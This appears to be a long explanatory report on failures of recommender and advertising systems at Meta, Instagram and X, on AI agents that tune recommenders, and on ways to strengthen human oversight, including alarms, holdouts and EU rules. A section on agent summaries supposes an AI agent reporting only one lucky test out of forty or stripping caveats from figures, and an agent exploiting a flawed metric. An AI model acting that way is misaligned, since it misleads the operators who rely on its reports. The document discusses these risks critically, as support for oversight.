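When a fault makes a recommender behave oddly, people may look for a motive. In August 2026, Instagram users began complaining that the app kept suggesting the 1999 song "Higher", by the rock band Creed, for their posts, including pictures of pets and salads. One user was fairly sure that the band was paying for it. In October, Instagram told CNN that it was a mistake and that its engineers were working on it (*Instagram is sorry it gave users too much Creed*, 2026). Users had also grown suspicious of a Soulja Boy song, but Instagram said that this one was genuinely popular.

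Users had no way to tell the two songs apart. Even Instagram's staff might not be able to do so from popularity figures, because suggesting a song makes more people use it. A fairer measure would be how often people choose the song when the app hasn't suggested it. An employee who looked at the most frequently suggested songs each week could probably have spotted the Creed error in August.

A fault can also look like a design decision. MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 X fixed a fault in its recommendation algorithm that may have filled people's main feeds with posts from accounts they didn't follow. Since X recommends such posts on purpose, a user who saw too many could reasonably have blamed company policy.

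The table compares how the better-documented faults came to light.

| Fault | How long it took to notice | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook promoted posts it should have demoted, 2021–22 | Over two years with little effect, then soon after the effect became large | Facebook's engineers |
| Instagram Reels recommended violent videos, February 2025 | One or two days between users' first reports and Meta's apology | Users |
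| Meta overspent advertisers' budgets, April 2023 | A few hours, overnight in the United States | Advertisers and their agencies |
| Meta's automated campaigns overspent, from February 2024 | Hours on the first day, but doubts about later episodes lasted for weeks | Advertisers and their agencies |
| Instagram suggested one song too often, 2026 | About two months between the first complaints and Instagram's confirmation | Users, then a journalist |

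Facebook's software was supposed to reduce the reach of posts by people who repeatedly shared misinformation. According to internal documents that The Verge obtained, a bug dating from 2019 had no noticeable impact until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Views of posts from repeat offenders rose by as much as 30%. The software also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers couldn't find the cause at first. The surge died down and returned several times before they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022.

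The internal report estimated that the failure had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks, though this doesn't mean that half of the posts were harmful. Meta confirmed the bug but told The Verge that it had caused only "small, temporary increases to internal metrics" and no meaningful long-term effect. Both accounts could be true, because a failure that mostly affects a small category of posts can be serious without changing the averages much. An operator who watched total engagement would have seen nothing wrong, and might even have welcomed the small increases.

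Facebook's engineers noticed the surge but had no quick way to find out which part of the system had failed. A routine check could take posts that the software should demote, run them through the ranking, and confirm that their scores fall. This might have led the engineers to the demotion step within days. It could have exposed the bug in 2019 only if the bug was already affecting demotion then.

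The Instagram Reels fault was obvious to users, who reported a stream of videos of people being beaten or killed. Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* dates these reports to a Tuesday, while CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* dates them to the Wednesday. On the Thursday, Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error, but it didn't explain the cause. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) reports that some of the videos had received millions of views, and that some people saw gore even with the app's sensitive-content filter at its strictest setting.

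Any employee who scrolled through an affected account could have recognised the fault. A test account with the strictest filter would have been especially useful, because almost any gore there is a sign of failure. Meta has not said how it found the error, so it may have noticed before users complained.

A CBS News investigation found that gore was still easy to reach on Instagram after the error was fixed. Gambling sites and other advertisers that Meta bans were paying owners of violent accounts to include their promotions, which gave those owners a reason to seek as many views as possible. An operator who treated the whole problem as a technical fault would have stopped looking too early, because part of it came from what the system and its users reward.

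### When automated advertising overspends

Advertisers on Meta commonly set a cost cap, which is the most they will pay for a result such as a sale, and a daily budget, which is the most they want to spend in a day. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch* explains that many advertisers set the daily budget at 10 to 20 times their expected spending, so that the campaign can continue if a celebrity mentions the product and brings in many cheap sales. On a normal day, the cost cap keeps spending far below the budget.

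On Sunday 23 April 2023, Meta's software stopped applying cost caps. The overspending lasted from about 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. Eastern time, according to AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?*. One advertiser with a daily budget of $50,000 usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday. By 9 a.m. that day, the account had spent $60,000 without producing any sales. Meta is allowed to exceed a daily budget by 25%, so the only limit still working was $62,500.

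The fault raised prices as well as spending. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* cites data from the analytics firm Varos on 3,000 advertisers. About 36% of them paid at least twice the normal price to show their ads, and prices rose significantly for another third. Advertisers whose caps had failed were presumably bidding against one another.

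No marketer could have predicted this fault, but one who understood the limits could have reduced the damage. A daily budget of $6,000 would have limited the loss to $7,500 while still allowing twice the usual spending. It would also have cut off sales on an unusually good day, so the choice depends on how much the company can afford to lose. The advertiser in the example would have investigated a $5,000 day, but planned to look at the figures on Monday. An automatic alert at $5,000 would have prompted that investigation before the rest of the money was spent.

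Advertisers waited weeks to get their money back. Meta announced on 2 May that some accounts would receive compensation, and Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch* reports that refunds began on 12 May but were inconsistent. AdExchanger found that advertisers who could speak to a human account manager had a large advantage. Some small businesses that had counted on sales to pay for the ads were short of cash while they waited.

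Another round of overspending began on 14 February 2024, this time in Advantage Plus shopping campaigns, a tool that chooses audiences automatically and was promoted by Meta as "set it and forget it". The Verge's *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024) reports that RC Williams, co-founder of a marketing agency, found the tool had spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets within a couple of hours. The price of a thousand showings had risen from under $28 to roughly $250, and the ads brought in almost no revenue. Meta acknowledged a bug on that day and refunded the agency almost a month later.

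The fault on the first day was easy to recognise because Williams checked the account and the price was far from normal. The following weeks were harder to interpret. Williams said the tool kept overspending and exceeding cost caps, and other advertisers reported campaigns that did well on some days and badly on others. One business owner said people kept asking, "Is it me?" or "Is it Meta?" A bad week could come from a fault, a weaker ad, more competition or bad luck, and the tool gave advertisers less detail about its targeting than before.

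Meta told The Verge in April that it had fixed a few technical issues and that the system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers. Its finance chief said that one Advantage Plus tool had reduced the cost of a click or other objective by 28%. This may well be true on average, but an agency can't use an average across all advertisers to judge whether its own campaigns are broken. The complaints don't show how common the problems were, because advertisers whose campaigns were doing well had little reason to contact a journalist.

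Williams's agency stopped using the tool in early April and went back to setting up campaigns by hand, which took perhaps 10 to 20 minutes longer. With so little extra work, an advertiser could keep a small manual campaign running beside the automated one. If costs jumped in both, competition or the ad itself would be a likely cause. If they jumped only in the automated campaign, the advertiser would have good reason to pause it and ask Meta for an explanation. Because the two campaigns would reach different people, the comparison couldn't reveal a slight difference in performance, but it should show a tenfold rise in price.

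## How much control is left to operators as automation advances?

When Meta's automated campaigns overspent in early 2024, one agency went back to setting up campaigns by hand. An agency doing the same now would have fewer manual settings to work with, because Meta has since removed or weakened many of them. Engineers at several large platforms have also begun to hand over their work on recommenders to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to write code, run it and act on the results.

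### What Meta's software now decides

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta planned to fully automate ad creation and targeting by the end of 2026. According to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, a business would submit a budget and a product image or web address. Meta's software would produce the pictures, video and text, choose the audience, and show different versions to people in different places.

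Most of the parts now exist under the name Advantage+. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) and Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* describe how it handles audience, placement and budget. The table also covers the ads themselves.

| Decision | What the software does | What the advertiser can still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Treats most targeting choices as suggestions | Location, minimum age, and a separate group of ads that excludes existing customers |
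| Placement | Chooses where in Meta's apps each ad appears | Exclusions for some goals, and block lists for the whole account |
| Budget | Divides the campaign's budget among groups of ads | The total, and optionally a cap on costs or bids |
| Creative content | Generates and alters images and text | The original material, and whether to opt out of particular features |
| What to try next | Uses past results to suggest new ads | Whether to run them |

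The software treats an entry such as "women aged 30 to 45" as a hint, though a marketer may think it limits who sees the ad. The "Advantage+" label can also mislead, because excluding one placement from one group of ads switches the label off for the whole campaign, even though the audience and budget can remain automated.

Advertisers have lost control over placement in stages. They used to be able to exclude a placement, such as Facebook's search results, completely. In October 2025 Meta introduced an option to spend up to 5% of the budget on each excluded placement, so ten excluded placements could still receive half the budget. PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90%* describes this option as on by default, so that advertisers had to switch it off. Meta's *Introducing Limited Spend on Excluded Placements in Marketing API* (2025) describes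 it as off unless developers switched it on. Both may be right, since the default could depend on which tool the advertiser used.

In August 2026 some advertisers received notices that exclusions would disappear altogether. By 12 October Meta had removed them for ads aimed at engagement, leads, app promotion or sales, according to *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance* (Hutchinson, 2026). Exclusions remained for ads aimed at awareness or traffic, though Hutchinson expected Meta to remove those too. Losing exclusions would also affect measurement, because automatic placement may make the audiences in an A/B test less alike.

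Advertisers can still lower their bid for an unwanted placement, but by at most 90%. In the simplified auction described earlier, this would reduce an ad's value from 20 cents to 2 cents. The ad would lose to a rival worth 15 cents but still win wherever the best rival is worth 1 cent. Placements that other advertisers avoid are likely to be cheap in this way. A company with a legal reason to stay out of a placement needs to block it completely. PPC Land points out that account-level controls can provide a firm limit, but an agency that runs several clients through one account can't set them separately for each client.

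Meta can also change ads that are already running. *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28* (Rijo, 2026) describes a feature that may open a product page inside the app when someone taps an ad. Advertisers could opt out, but only if they knew about the change. *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the terms making advertisers responsible for Meta's AI edits from that date also allow Meta to crawl their websites.

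The newest tools affect what advertisers try next. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) described a tool that turns performance data into advertisers' "next creative decision". If the software learns from ads that reached different audiences, it could repeat the landscaper's mistake of preferring the ad that keen gardeners happened to see.

Meta appears close to its goal for small shops that want sales, though they still have to choose an objective and supply some material. Meta reported that over 9 million small businesses used at least one of its AI creative tools. Its end-to-end Advantage+ products brought in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion, just under a third of its annualised advertising revenue for that quarter. The rest presumably includes revenue from campaigns in which advertisers kept at least one of these decisions, and from campaigns with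 goals that Advantage+ doesn't cover.

### Reporting at Meta and Google

In April 2026 Meta announced new transparency rules for ad-buying tools, which apply to outside companies that buy ads for advertisers but not to Meta's own reports. *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions* (Medina, 2026) explains that from 3 February 2027 such a company must disclose, if the advertiser asks, how much it spent on Meta ads and how much it charged in fees. It must also disclose the campaign's settings, its results or both.

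This should help a shop that pays an agency $5,000 a month without knowing how much of it buys ads. But the shop has to ask, and the rules don't require Meta to explain why its software chose an audience or to report how many sales the ads caused.

Google's equivalent is Performance Max, which puts ads across Google's services into one campaign. According to Closed Loop's *Meta Ads Automation*, Performance Max automates budgeting, bidding and often delivery. In 2025 Google announced a report that splits a campaign's results by channel, such as Search and YouTube. An advertiser can use it to see whether most of the money is going to a channel that brings few sales. But the report shows the sales that Google credits to each channel, not the sales that would have been lost without the ads. On either platform, an advertiser needs a holdout to measure those lost sales.

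Advertisers wouldn't regain much control by moving to another social network. EMARKETER's *Meta shifts campaign control from marketers to AI* reports that all six major US social media companies offer automated campaigns. But some other ad sellers have added controls. In 2025, Microsoft introduced lists that can block up to 10,000 websites, according to PPC Land.

### When the seller reports the results

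Meta has published several figures in support of automation. In 2022 it reported that automated shopping campaigns had a 12% lower cost per purchase across 15 A/B tests. *Removal of Detailed Targeting Exclusions* (Alston and Hakobyan, 2025) cites a test in which the median cost per conversion was 22.6% lower without the exclusions. Meta also says that automatic placement reduced the cost per action by 11.7% on average in an experiment, but it hasn't published the sample size, the dates or how the advertisers in the manual group chose their placements. The product browsing feature raised conversions by 3% in a test of 117,700 advertisers.

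These figures may be accurate and still give a poor picture of what automation adds, because a lower cost per recorded purchase can come from finding people who were about to buy anyway. Suppose an advertiser spends $10,000 on a manual campaign and $10,000 on an automated one, with these invented results:

| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded purchases | 400 | 500 |
| Cost per recorded purchase | $25 | $20 |
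| Purchases that would have happened anyway | 200 | 320 |
| Extra purchases | 200 | 180 |
| Cost per extra purchase | $50 | $56 |

The automated campaign looks 20% cheaper, but each extra purchase costs 11% more. A Lift test of both campaigns would show this.

The measurement company Haus has looked for this effect in data from outside Meta. It examined 640 tests over 18 months, mostly by turning ads off in some regions and comparing total sales there with sales elsewhere. AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn't Always The Advantage (But It's Complicated)* reports that Advantage+ beat manual campaigns in 42% of tests. It also brought in 12% less extra revenue per dollar of advertising, although its daily spending was 18% lower. The lower return is a little surprising, since an advertiser's first dollars usually bring the best return. Haus's chief strategy officer, Olivia Kory,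 suggested that the software might be so good at finding buyers that it was "targeting people who are already going to buy".

Haus sells such tests, so it gains when advertisers doubt the platforms' figures. Its clients are unusual in spending an average of just over $1 million a month on Meta. The study predates recent changes to Meta's software. Its result of 42% also means automation was the better choice for many brands. Some of its findings favour Meta. According to Kory, advertisers who count only purchases that follow a click underestimate Meta's effect by about 15% on average. The study is good evidence that automation does not always help, but it gives a particular advertiser little reason to avoid it.

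Meta has a conflict of interest because it sells the ads, chooses who sees them, counts the purchases and decides which experiments to publish. According to Rijo, a former employee alleged in a 2025 tribunal complaint that Meta had inflated the reported return on its Shops ads by counting shipping fees and taxes as revenue. If that were true, a $50 purchase with $5 of shipping and $10 of tax would count as $65, overstating the return by 30%.

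Meta's "opportunity score" grades an advertiser's account against Meta's own recommendations. Meta reported that the cost of acquiring a customer fell by 7% to 9% in its tests, but it warns that a high score doesn't reflect actual or future performance. A marketer could easily read a high score as a sign that the ads are working, when it mainly shows that the account follows Meta's advice.

The conflict has limits, because an advertiser whose sales don't grow will eventually spend less. A large brand can check Meta's figures by turning off ads in a few regions. A small shop rarely has enough sales for this test, so the businesses with the most to gain from automation are the least able to tell whether it works.

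### How an agent improves a recommender

A company that runs its own recommender avoids the seller's conflict of interest, but it still has to judge whether changes to the system are improvements. Engineers usually propose a change, write the code, train the new model, test it on old data and then try the best versions on real users. AI agents can now do much of this work. *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed largely at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, that uses a bandit algorithm to choose among directions for changing the model, such as "adjust the learning rate" or "change the architecture".

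1. Experts choose the objective, the score that will measure progress, and the list of arms.
2. The bandit uses Thompson sampling to pick several arms, based on how often each has succeeded so far.
3. For each arm, a language model forms a hypothesis and writes the code. It can read notes on earlier successes and failures, but it can't choose a different direction.
4. The system trains each new version separately and scores it on validation data, which it sets aside for comparing versions.
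5. An arm succeeds if its version beats the average of the group and is at least as good as the current best model. The top version replaces the current best only if it has a higher score.
6. When progress stalls, the bandit may try a larger structural change. The agent then gets a few rounds to tune it, and the system restores the old model if the new one still isn't clearly better.
7. When the computing budget runs out, the researchers score the final model once on test data that neither the bandit nor the language model has seen.

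Suppose the current model scores 0.600 and four new versions score 0.606, 0.602, 0.598 and 0.590, an average change of −0.001. The first two count as successes and the others as failures. If each version came from a different arm's first trial, the bandit's estimated chance of success would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 for the first two arms and fall to 1/3 for the others. Only the 0.606 version would become the new model.

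The final test matters because the system keeps the version with the highest validation score, and some of that score is luck, as it is with a bandit's best-looking arm. If the agent also had access to the test data, it could keep making changes until the test score looked good too, and the engineers would have no fair estimate of the version's performance.

Ling and colleagues tested RecHarness on Amazon review data, allowing 12 hours of graphics processor time for each model. Averaged over four product categories, one common model, SASRec, initially included the customer's next item among its top ten suggestions in 50% of cases. This rose to 56% after RecHarness modified the model, and to 52% after a competing agent, MLE-STAR, did so.

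The researchers also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. The final validation score was 0.637 when the bandit chose the direction, 0.589 when the language model chose, and 0.574 when the choice was random. The language model wrote all the code, but it was only slightly better than chance at choosing the direction. This supports leaving that choice to the bandit and the coding to the language model, at least for this model and budget.

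Kuaishou then ran a seven-day test of a change found by RecHarness, using 10% of the traffic in its short-video advertising system. The change helped the model connect a user's recent shopping actions. A measure of value to advertisers rose by 2.1%, revenue by 0.53% and exposure by 0.56%, all statistically significant increases. If "exposure" means the number of ads shown, revenue per ad hardly changed, and Kuaishou earned more because it showed more ads. An executive who saw only the revenue figure might conclude that each ad was earning more. The test also doesn't show whether users minded any extra ads, and a week would be too short to find out.

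### Agents at work in 2026

Other companies also used agents on live recommenders in 2026. At YouTube, one agent quickly screens ideas against proxy metrics, and another tests those that pass on real users. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) reports that, on average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on a metric for YouTube as a whole, and 73% on a metric for the part of the site being changed. This is strong evidence that agents can match experienced engineers at finding gains. It is weaker evidence of how often the agents fail, because the comparison covers only changes good enough to launch.

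Kuaishou's *AgentX* (2026) goes further than RecHarness. It generates proposals, writes production code, tests the changes live with safeguards, and uses the results to improve its own agents. Meta also said in July that agents were helping to test changes to how it ranks posts.

Most of these systems leave people in charge of some steps. *AgenticRecTune* (2026), *AutoLR* (2026) and *MLE Agents* (2026) divide the work as follows, with RecHarness for comparison.

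| System | What agents do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| RecHarness | Choose among permitted directions, write the code and compare versions | The objective, the validation score and the list of directions |
| AgenticRecTune | Propose settings, schedule the live test and collect the results | Review before each live test starts |
| AutoLR | Find evidence, write the code, train models and evaluate them offline | Later steps, including the launch review |
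| MLE Agents | Search for and build better models | The objective, changes of direction, the final review and the live test |

The MLE agents raised search volume by 0.23% in a live test, partly with designs that the team had never tried. More searches could mean that users found the service more useful, or that they had to search again because the first results were poor. Someone who knows the product still has to decide which is more likely, and whether search volume is the right target. An agent that tries more changes each month will find the flaws in a metric sooner. If the metric rewards moreish videos, the agent will probably find ways to recommend more of them.

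Human review may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears in the table. If agents produce ten times as many proposals, a reviewer has a tenth of the time for each one. Bainbridge's argument about lost skills applies too, because engineers who no longer build models get less practice at noticing faults in them.

### Does an agent's summary prevent misreading?

Operators increasingly read an AI agent's account of their results. In April 2026, advertisers became able to connect outside agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to Meta's ad system, and by August Meta AI could answer questions about their campaigns. In October, Meta was testing improved conversational guidance, according to *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026).

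A good agent with access to the log would have helped the three marketers who tried Maher and colleagues' dashboard. It could have calculated a margin of error and explained the "expected benefit" column.

An outside agent has no stake in how much an advertiser spends on Meta, but it still relies on Meta's count of purchases. If nobody ran a holdout, the agent can't supply the missing evidence and can only describe Meta's figures more clearly. A fluent description may make those figures more convincing than they should be.

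A short summary of *RecSys Factory* (2026) could hide important limits on its results. The paper reports on agents that worked on three recommender businesses over 78 days. For one business, the estimated probability that a change was an improvement was 100%, because all 20 trials, run with slightly different settings, showed a gain. The paper's caveats put the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 83.9%. For another business, the gains of 10% to 31% were a range across seven groups of users, with no margin of error for any group and no correction for multiple comparisons. The paper states these limits, but an agent that summarised it as "100% probability of improvement" would mislead the reader even though the figure appears in the paper.

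Summaries can also leave out failed attempts. Suppose an agent runs 40 live tests of changes that have no effect, and each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant gain by luck. The chance of at least one such gain is 64%. If the agent reports only that test, the operator will see a significant result from a properly randomised experiment and have no reason to doubt it, whereas an engineer who had run all 40 tests by hand would know about the other 39.

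An agent's summary will therefore probably make operators less likely to misunderstand a term or overlook a reported margin of error. But it may make them more likely to miss problems the summary omits, such as the lack of a holdout or 39 failed tests, especially when the same agent proposed the change, judged it and wrote the report.

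## What makes human oversight of a recommender more effective?

A marketer who reads only an agent's summary can't notice that nobody ran a holdout. A company can reduce such mistakes by limiting what the policy may do, collecting the missing evidence, or changing what operators see and practise. The table lists seven ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Error it can catch | Most relevant evidence |
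|---|---|---|
| Limits on the policy | Harm that people can name in advance | Two health-app trials |
| Permanent holdout | A bandit that has become worse than the default | Twitter and a German news site |
| Automatic alarms | Technical faults | The same health-app trials |
| Screening of overrides | Careless overrides | Price experiments at Zalando |
| Margins of error and sample sizes | Luck that looks like success | Three interviews and laboratory studies |
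| Policies that people can read as rules | Choices that nobody intended | Experiments with apartment prices |
| Practice with faulty systems | Faults that operators overlook | Studies that planted errors |

None of this research compared operators who had a given arrangement with operators who ran the same recommender without it, so the benefit to a marketer is mostly inferred from how the arrangement works.

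### Limits on the policy

A cap sets a maximum, such as three offers per player per week. A minimum-exposure rule gives every arm at least a set share of showings, and an exclusion keeps an item away from some or all users. The software applies these limits before anyone sees the result, so they work even when no operator is watching. But they cover only the harms that somebody thought of, and they don't show whether the permitted choices are any good.

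Minimum exposure also helps with measurement, because it keeps propensities high enough for off-policy evaluation. Suppose a bandit has five arms, the best earns 6 cents more per showing than each of the others, and every arm must get at least 5% of showings. The four weaker arms then get at least 20% of showings, which costs at least 1.2 cents per showing on average. With 20 arms, the same rule would give every arm exactly 5% of showings, so the bandit could not favour the best one.

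*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes trials of health apps in which the researchers checked two limits, one on the number of messages each person received and the other on the probability with which the algorithm sent one. They never detected a breach, so the trials can't show how much harm the limits would prevent, though a check that finds nothing takes very little effort.

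A limit can fail when the software that enforces it fails, as Meta's cost caps did in 2023. It is safer to have a separate program count what users received or what a campaign spent.

### A holdout that never ends

A holdout is a group of users who don't get personalised recommendations. If a company ends its holdout after a bandit algorithm has performed well, it can no longer tell whether the algorithm is getting worse. Twitter could measure how much personalisation amplified politicians' tweets only because it had kept a large group of users on a feed without personalisation.

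A holdout exposes large problems sooner than small ones. Suppose a game has 100,000 players a month and holds out 10% of them, and one player in ten makes a single $10 purchase each month. One month's comparison has a standard error of about 3 cents per player, so it will usually detect a difference of 9 cents but not one of 3 cents. Twelve months of data will usually detect a difference of about 2.6 cents, provided that spending in one month is unrelated to spending in the next. Adding more months helps less if the same few players spend heavily every month.

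Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the bandit is exactly as good as the default, there is a 26% chance that at least one of 12 monthly comparisons will show a statistically significant loss. The company should decide in advance that one bad month leads to an investigation, not a shutdown. It should also keep the default up to date, because the bandit will look better than it is if the holdout group still gets an offer the company would otherwise have dropped years ago.

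Somebody also has to read the comparison. The German news site was running one when a coding error damaged its algorithm, but nobody noticed for six days.

### Automatic alarms

Trella and colleagues' two trials show how software can do some of this watching. One tested Oralytics, the toothbrushing app mentioned earlier, with 79 people for 70 days each. The other tested MiWaves, an app to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis, with 122 people for 30 days each. Twice a day, each app's algorithm decided whether to send a message, much as a bandit with two arms would. The researchers recommend listing possible faults before launch and sorting them by severity:

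- **Red** faults harm users or ruin the data, for example by sending far too many messages or failing to save records. Engineers get an automatic email and must act immediately.
- **Yellow** faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, for example because information about the user is missing. Engineers also get an email but have more time.
- **Green** items need only a written record, so that analysts can later allow for what happened.

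The researchers also recommend choosing a fallback for each fault in advance. If the MiWaves algorithm couldn't make a decision, the software sent a message with a probability of 0.5. Oralytics stored a backup schedule on each person's phone, and the algorithm left unusable new data out of its next update. A shop could similarly show the default offer and keep using yesterday's model.

Several faults occurred during the trials:

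| Fault | Effect on users | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice | They got messages from the backup schedule | Engineers restarted it, and it worked again the next day |
| The Oralytics algorithm lost its database connection three times | They got messages that weren't personalised | Engineers restarted the database but had not found the cause |
| The MiWaves server twice ran short of memory | The crashes could have stopped messages | Engineers added memory and an alarm, which later went off once |
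| Staff removed fraudulent MiWaves participants, but the algorithm's list still included them | Some people got decisions meant for others | Engineers fixed it within a day |
| Oralytics software did not wait for every schedule to arrive | Some people got blank schedules | Staff noticed, and engineers fixed it the next business day |

Trella and colleagues conclude that critical faults would have gone undetected without their monitoring systems. This is plausible, but they had no comparison trial without monitoring, and staff themselves found the blank schedules when they saw that few participants had messages scheduled. The algorithm was working correctly at the time, so an alarm that monitored only the algorithm would have missed the problem. The mix-up between participants would be even harder to spot in a shop, because each customer would still get a plausible offer.

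Fallbacks can also hide faults. A shop that shows the default offer whenever its bandit crashes may go weeks without personalisation and without anyone noticing. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, so the dashboard should show how often the software used a fallback.

A companion paper, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), says many of its ideas should carry over to advertising, online education and user interface testing. The German coding error supports this, because it cut off new data about readers' interests, and an alarm for missing data would probably have caught it within a day.

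Too many alarms can be as bad as none, since false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation. Suppose software checks 50 figures a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If a real fault occurs once every three months, the marketer will get about 45 false alarms for each real one. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% would cut the number to four or five, but the software would miss smaller faults. Sorting alarms by severity helps because the marketer can leave most of them until the next working day. The MiWaves team knowingly left one fault in place because it affected less than 3% of decisions.

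These alarms catch technical faults, not bad goals. Every check could pass while a bandit promotes bundles that players regret buying.

### Checking overrides before they take effect

At Zalando, forecasts helped distinguish price cuts that increased profit from those that didn't. A company could show operators such forecasts when they enter an override. If a marketer tried to show every player the $5 pack, the software would display the predicted loss and, above a certain amount, ask for a reason or a colleague's approval.

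However, the forecast comes from the model that the marketer is trying to correct. If a popular streamer is about to feature the $5 pack, the model will still predict a loss. The software would then flag an override that the company should allow, so asking for a reason is safer than blocking the change. The company could also test the forecasts by allowing a random half of the flagged overrides and comparing the results.

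Zalando's experiments did not include a check like this, so they don't show how managers would react to one. Some might give up good overrides to avoid the paperwork, or learn which reasons always get approval.

### Showing how much evidence there is

The marketers who tried Maher and colleagues' dashboard asked whether its results were statistically significant. In the earlier example with 1,000 players, a dashboard could make this clear by showing "+$0.16, probably between −$0.24 and +$0.56" instead of just "+$0.16". The marketer would see immediately that the bandit might be losing money.

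A count of players is less reliable, because a few players with large weights can dominate an off-policy estimate. Statisticians allow for this with the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of each player who saw the baseline. Suppose the bandit shows the baseline with probability 0.5 to 200 new players and with probability 0.01 to 800 established ones. About 100 new players see it, each with a weight of 2, and about eight established players, each with a weight of 100. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 80,400, so the effective sample size is about 12. A dashboard that reported 108 players would make the estimate look much more reliable than it is.

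Showing uncertainty doesn't always improve decisions. In the experiment with law school test questions, showing predicted probabilities led people to reject more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. A marketer who sees a wide uncertainty range might shut down a good bandit. It would help to also show what the operator could do about the uncertainty, such as "about 5,500 more players needed to rule out zero if the gain stays the same".

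### Policies that people can read

A company could also replace the bandit's complicated policy with a few rules. Suppose that the bandit that chooses between packs A and B also knows how often people play. Expected spending per showing (with invented figures) is as follows:

| Player | Share of players | Pack A | Pack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid before, plays daily | 30% | 24 cents | 18 cents |
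| Paid before, plays less often | 20% | 14 cents | 18 cents |
| Never paid | 50% | 2 cents | 6 cents |

If everyone sees pack B, the game earns 12 cents per player. Showing pack A to players who have paid before and B to everyone else earns 13 cents, and the best possible policy earns 13.8 cents. The simple rule therefore earns 0.8 cents less per player than the best policy, or $8,000 a month less with a million players. Here the company can recover the whole amount by showing A only to players who have paid before and play daily.

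With eight context fields, matching the bandit's choices might take dozens of conditions, too many for anyone to follow. Three yes-or-no questions divide players into at most eight groups, which a marketer can check one by one. The company can estimate how much worse these simpler rules perform from the log, or by applying them to a random group of players. If it has too few players to detect a difference, it has little reason to prefer the policy that nobody can read. The software should still show some offers at random so the company can tell when the rules are out of date.

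Rules that only describe the bandit's choices are riskier than rules that make the choices. A description might match the bandit's choices for 95% of players but be wrong about the other 5%, and those may be the players for whom the bandit is making mistakes.

People who can read a policy may still miss its mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's formula were often worse at correcting an absurd price than those who didn't. Rules are useful mainly because the marketer can predict how a change will affect each group and object if some players would get an unsuitable offer.

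### Practising on faulty systems

Bainbridge argued that operators of very reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely see a failure. A company can let them practise without affecting customers by adding a fault to an old log and displaying the results on a copy of the dashboard. The fault might be an uplift from three chance purchases, a model that stopped updating, or mixed-up customer records.

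The exercise must include working systems as well as faulty ones, or operators could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Suppose a marketer sees ten faulty dashboards and ten working ones, and flags nine of the faulty ones and seven of the working ones. A colleague flags seven of the faulty ones and one of the working ones. The first marketer catches more faults but would also interrupt most of the working systems.

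The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study noticed an average of only 2.5 of six planted problems, but the study did not test whether practice would help them notice more. In the Mars landing experiments, all the participants practised with feedback, so the results can't show what difference it made.

Practice could also make operators too suspicious, since half of the practice systems are faulty and a real one may fail only a few times a year. People also look harder when they know they are being tested, so a company could occasionally put a practice case in the marketer's normal weekly report, as long as it tells the marketer it was an exercise before they act on it.

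### What European law requires

A company can adopt any of these arrangements voluntarily. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act make some forms of oversight and transparency compulsory. The main provisions, as they stand in December 2026, are:

| Provision | Who or what it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms with recommenders | Explain the main parameters to users | Already applies |
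| DSA, Article 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess risks to users and society | Already applies |
| DSA, Article 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Reduce those risks | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Support AI literacy among staff | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Make effective human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

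Article 27 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to set out in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender and any options for changing them. The parameters must include the most significant criteria for suggesting something to a user. This duty isn't limited to very large platforms (Verfassungsblog, 2023), though the DSA exempts most micro and small enterprises.

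The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and distributes it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. A newspaper's homepage or a game that sells its own bundles would normally fall outside this definition. Articles 34 and 35 apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must consider how their recommender's design contributes to risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and may have to change the design. None of the three articles requires a company to keep a holdout.

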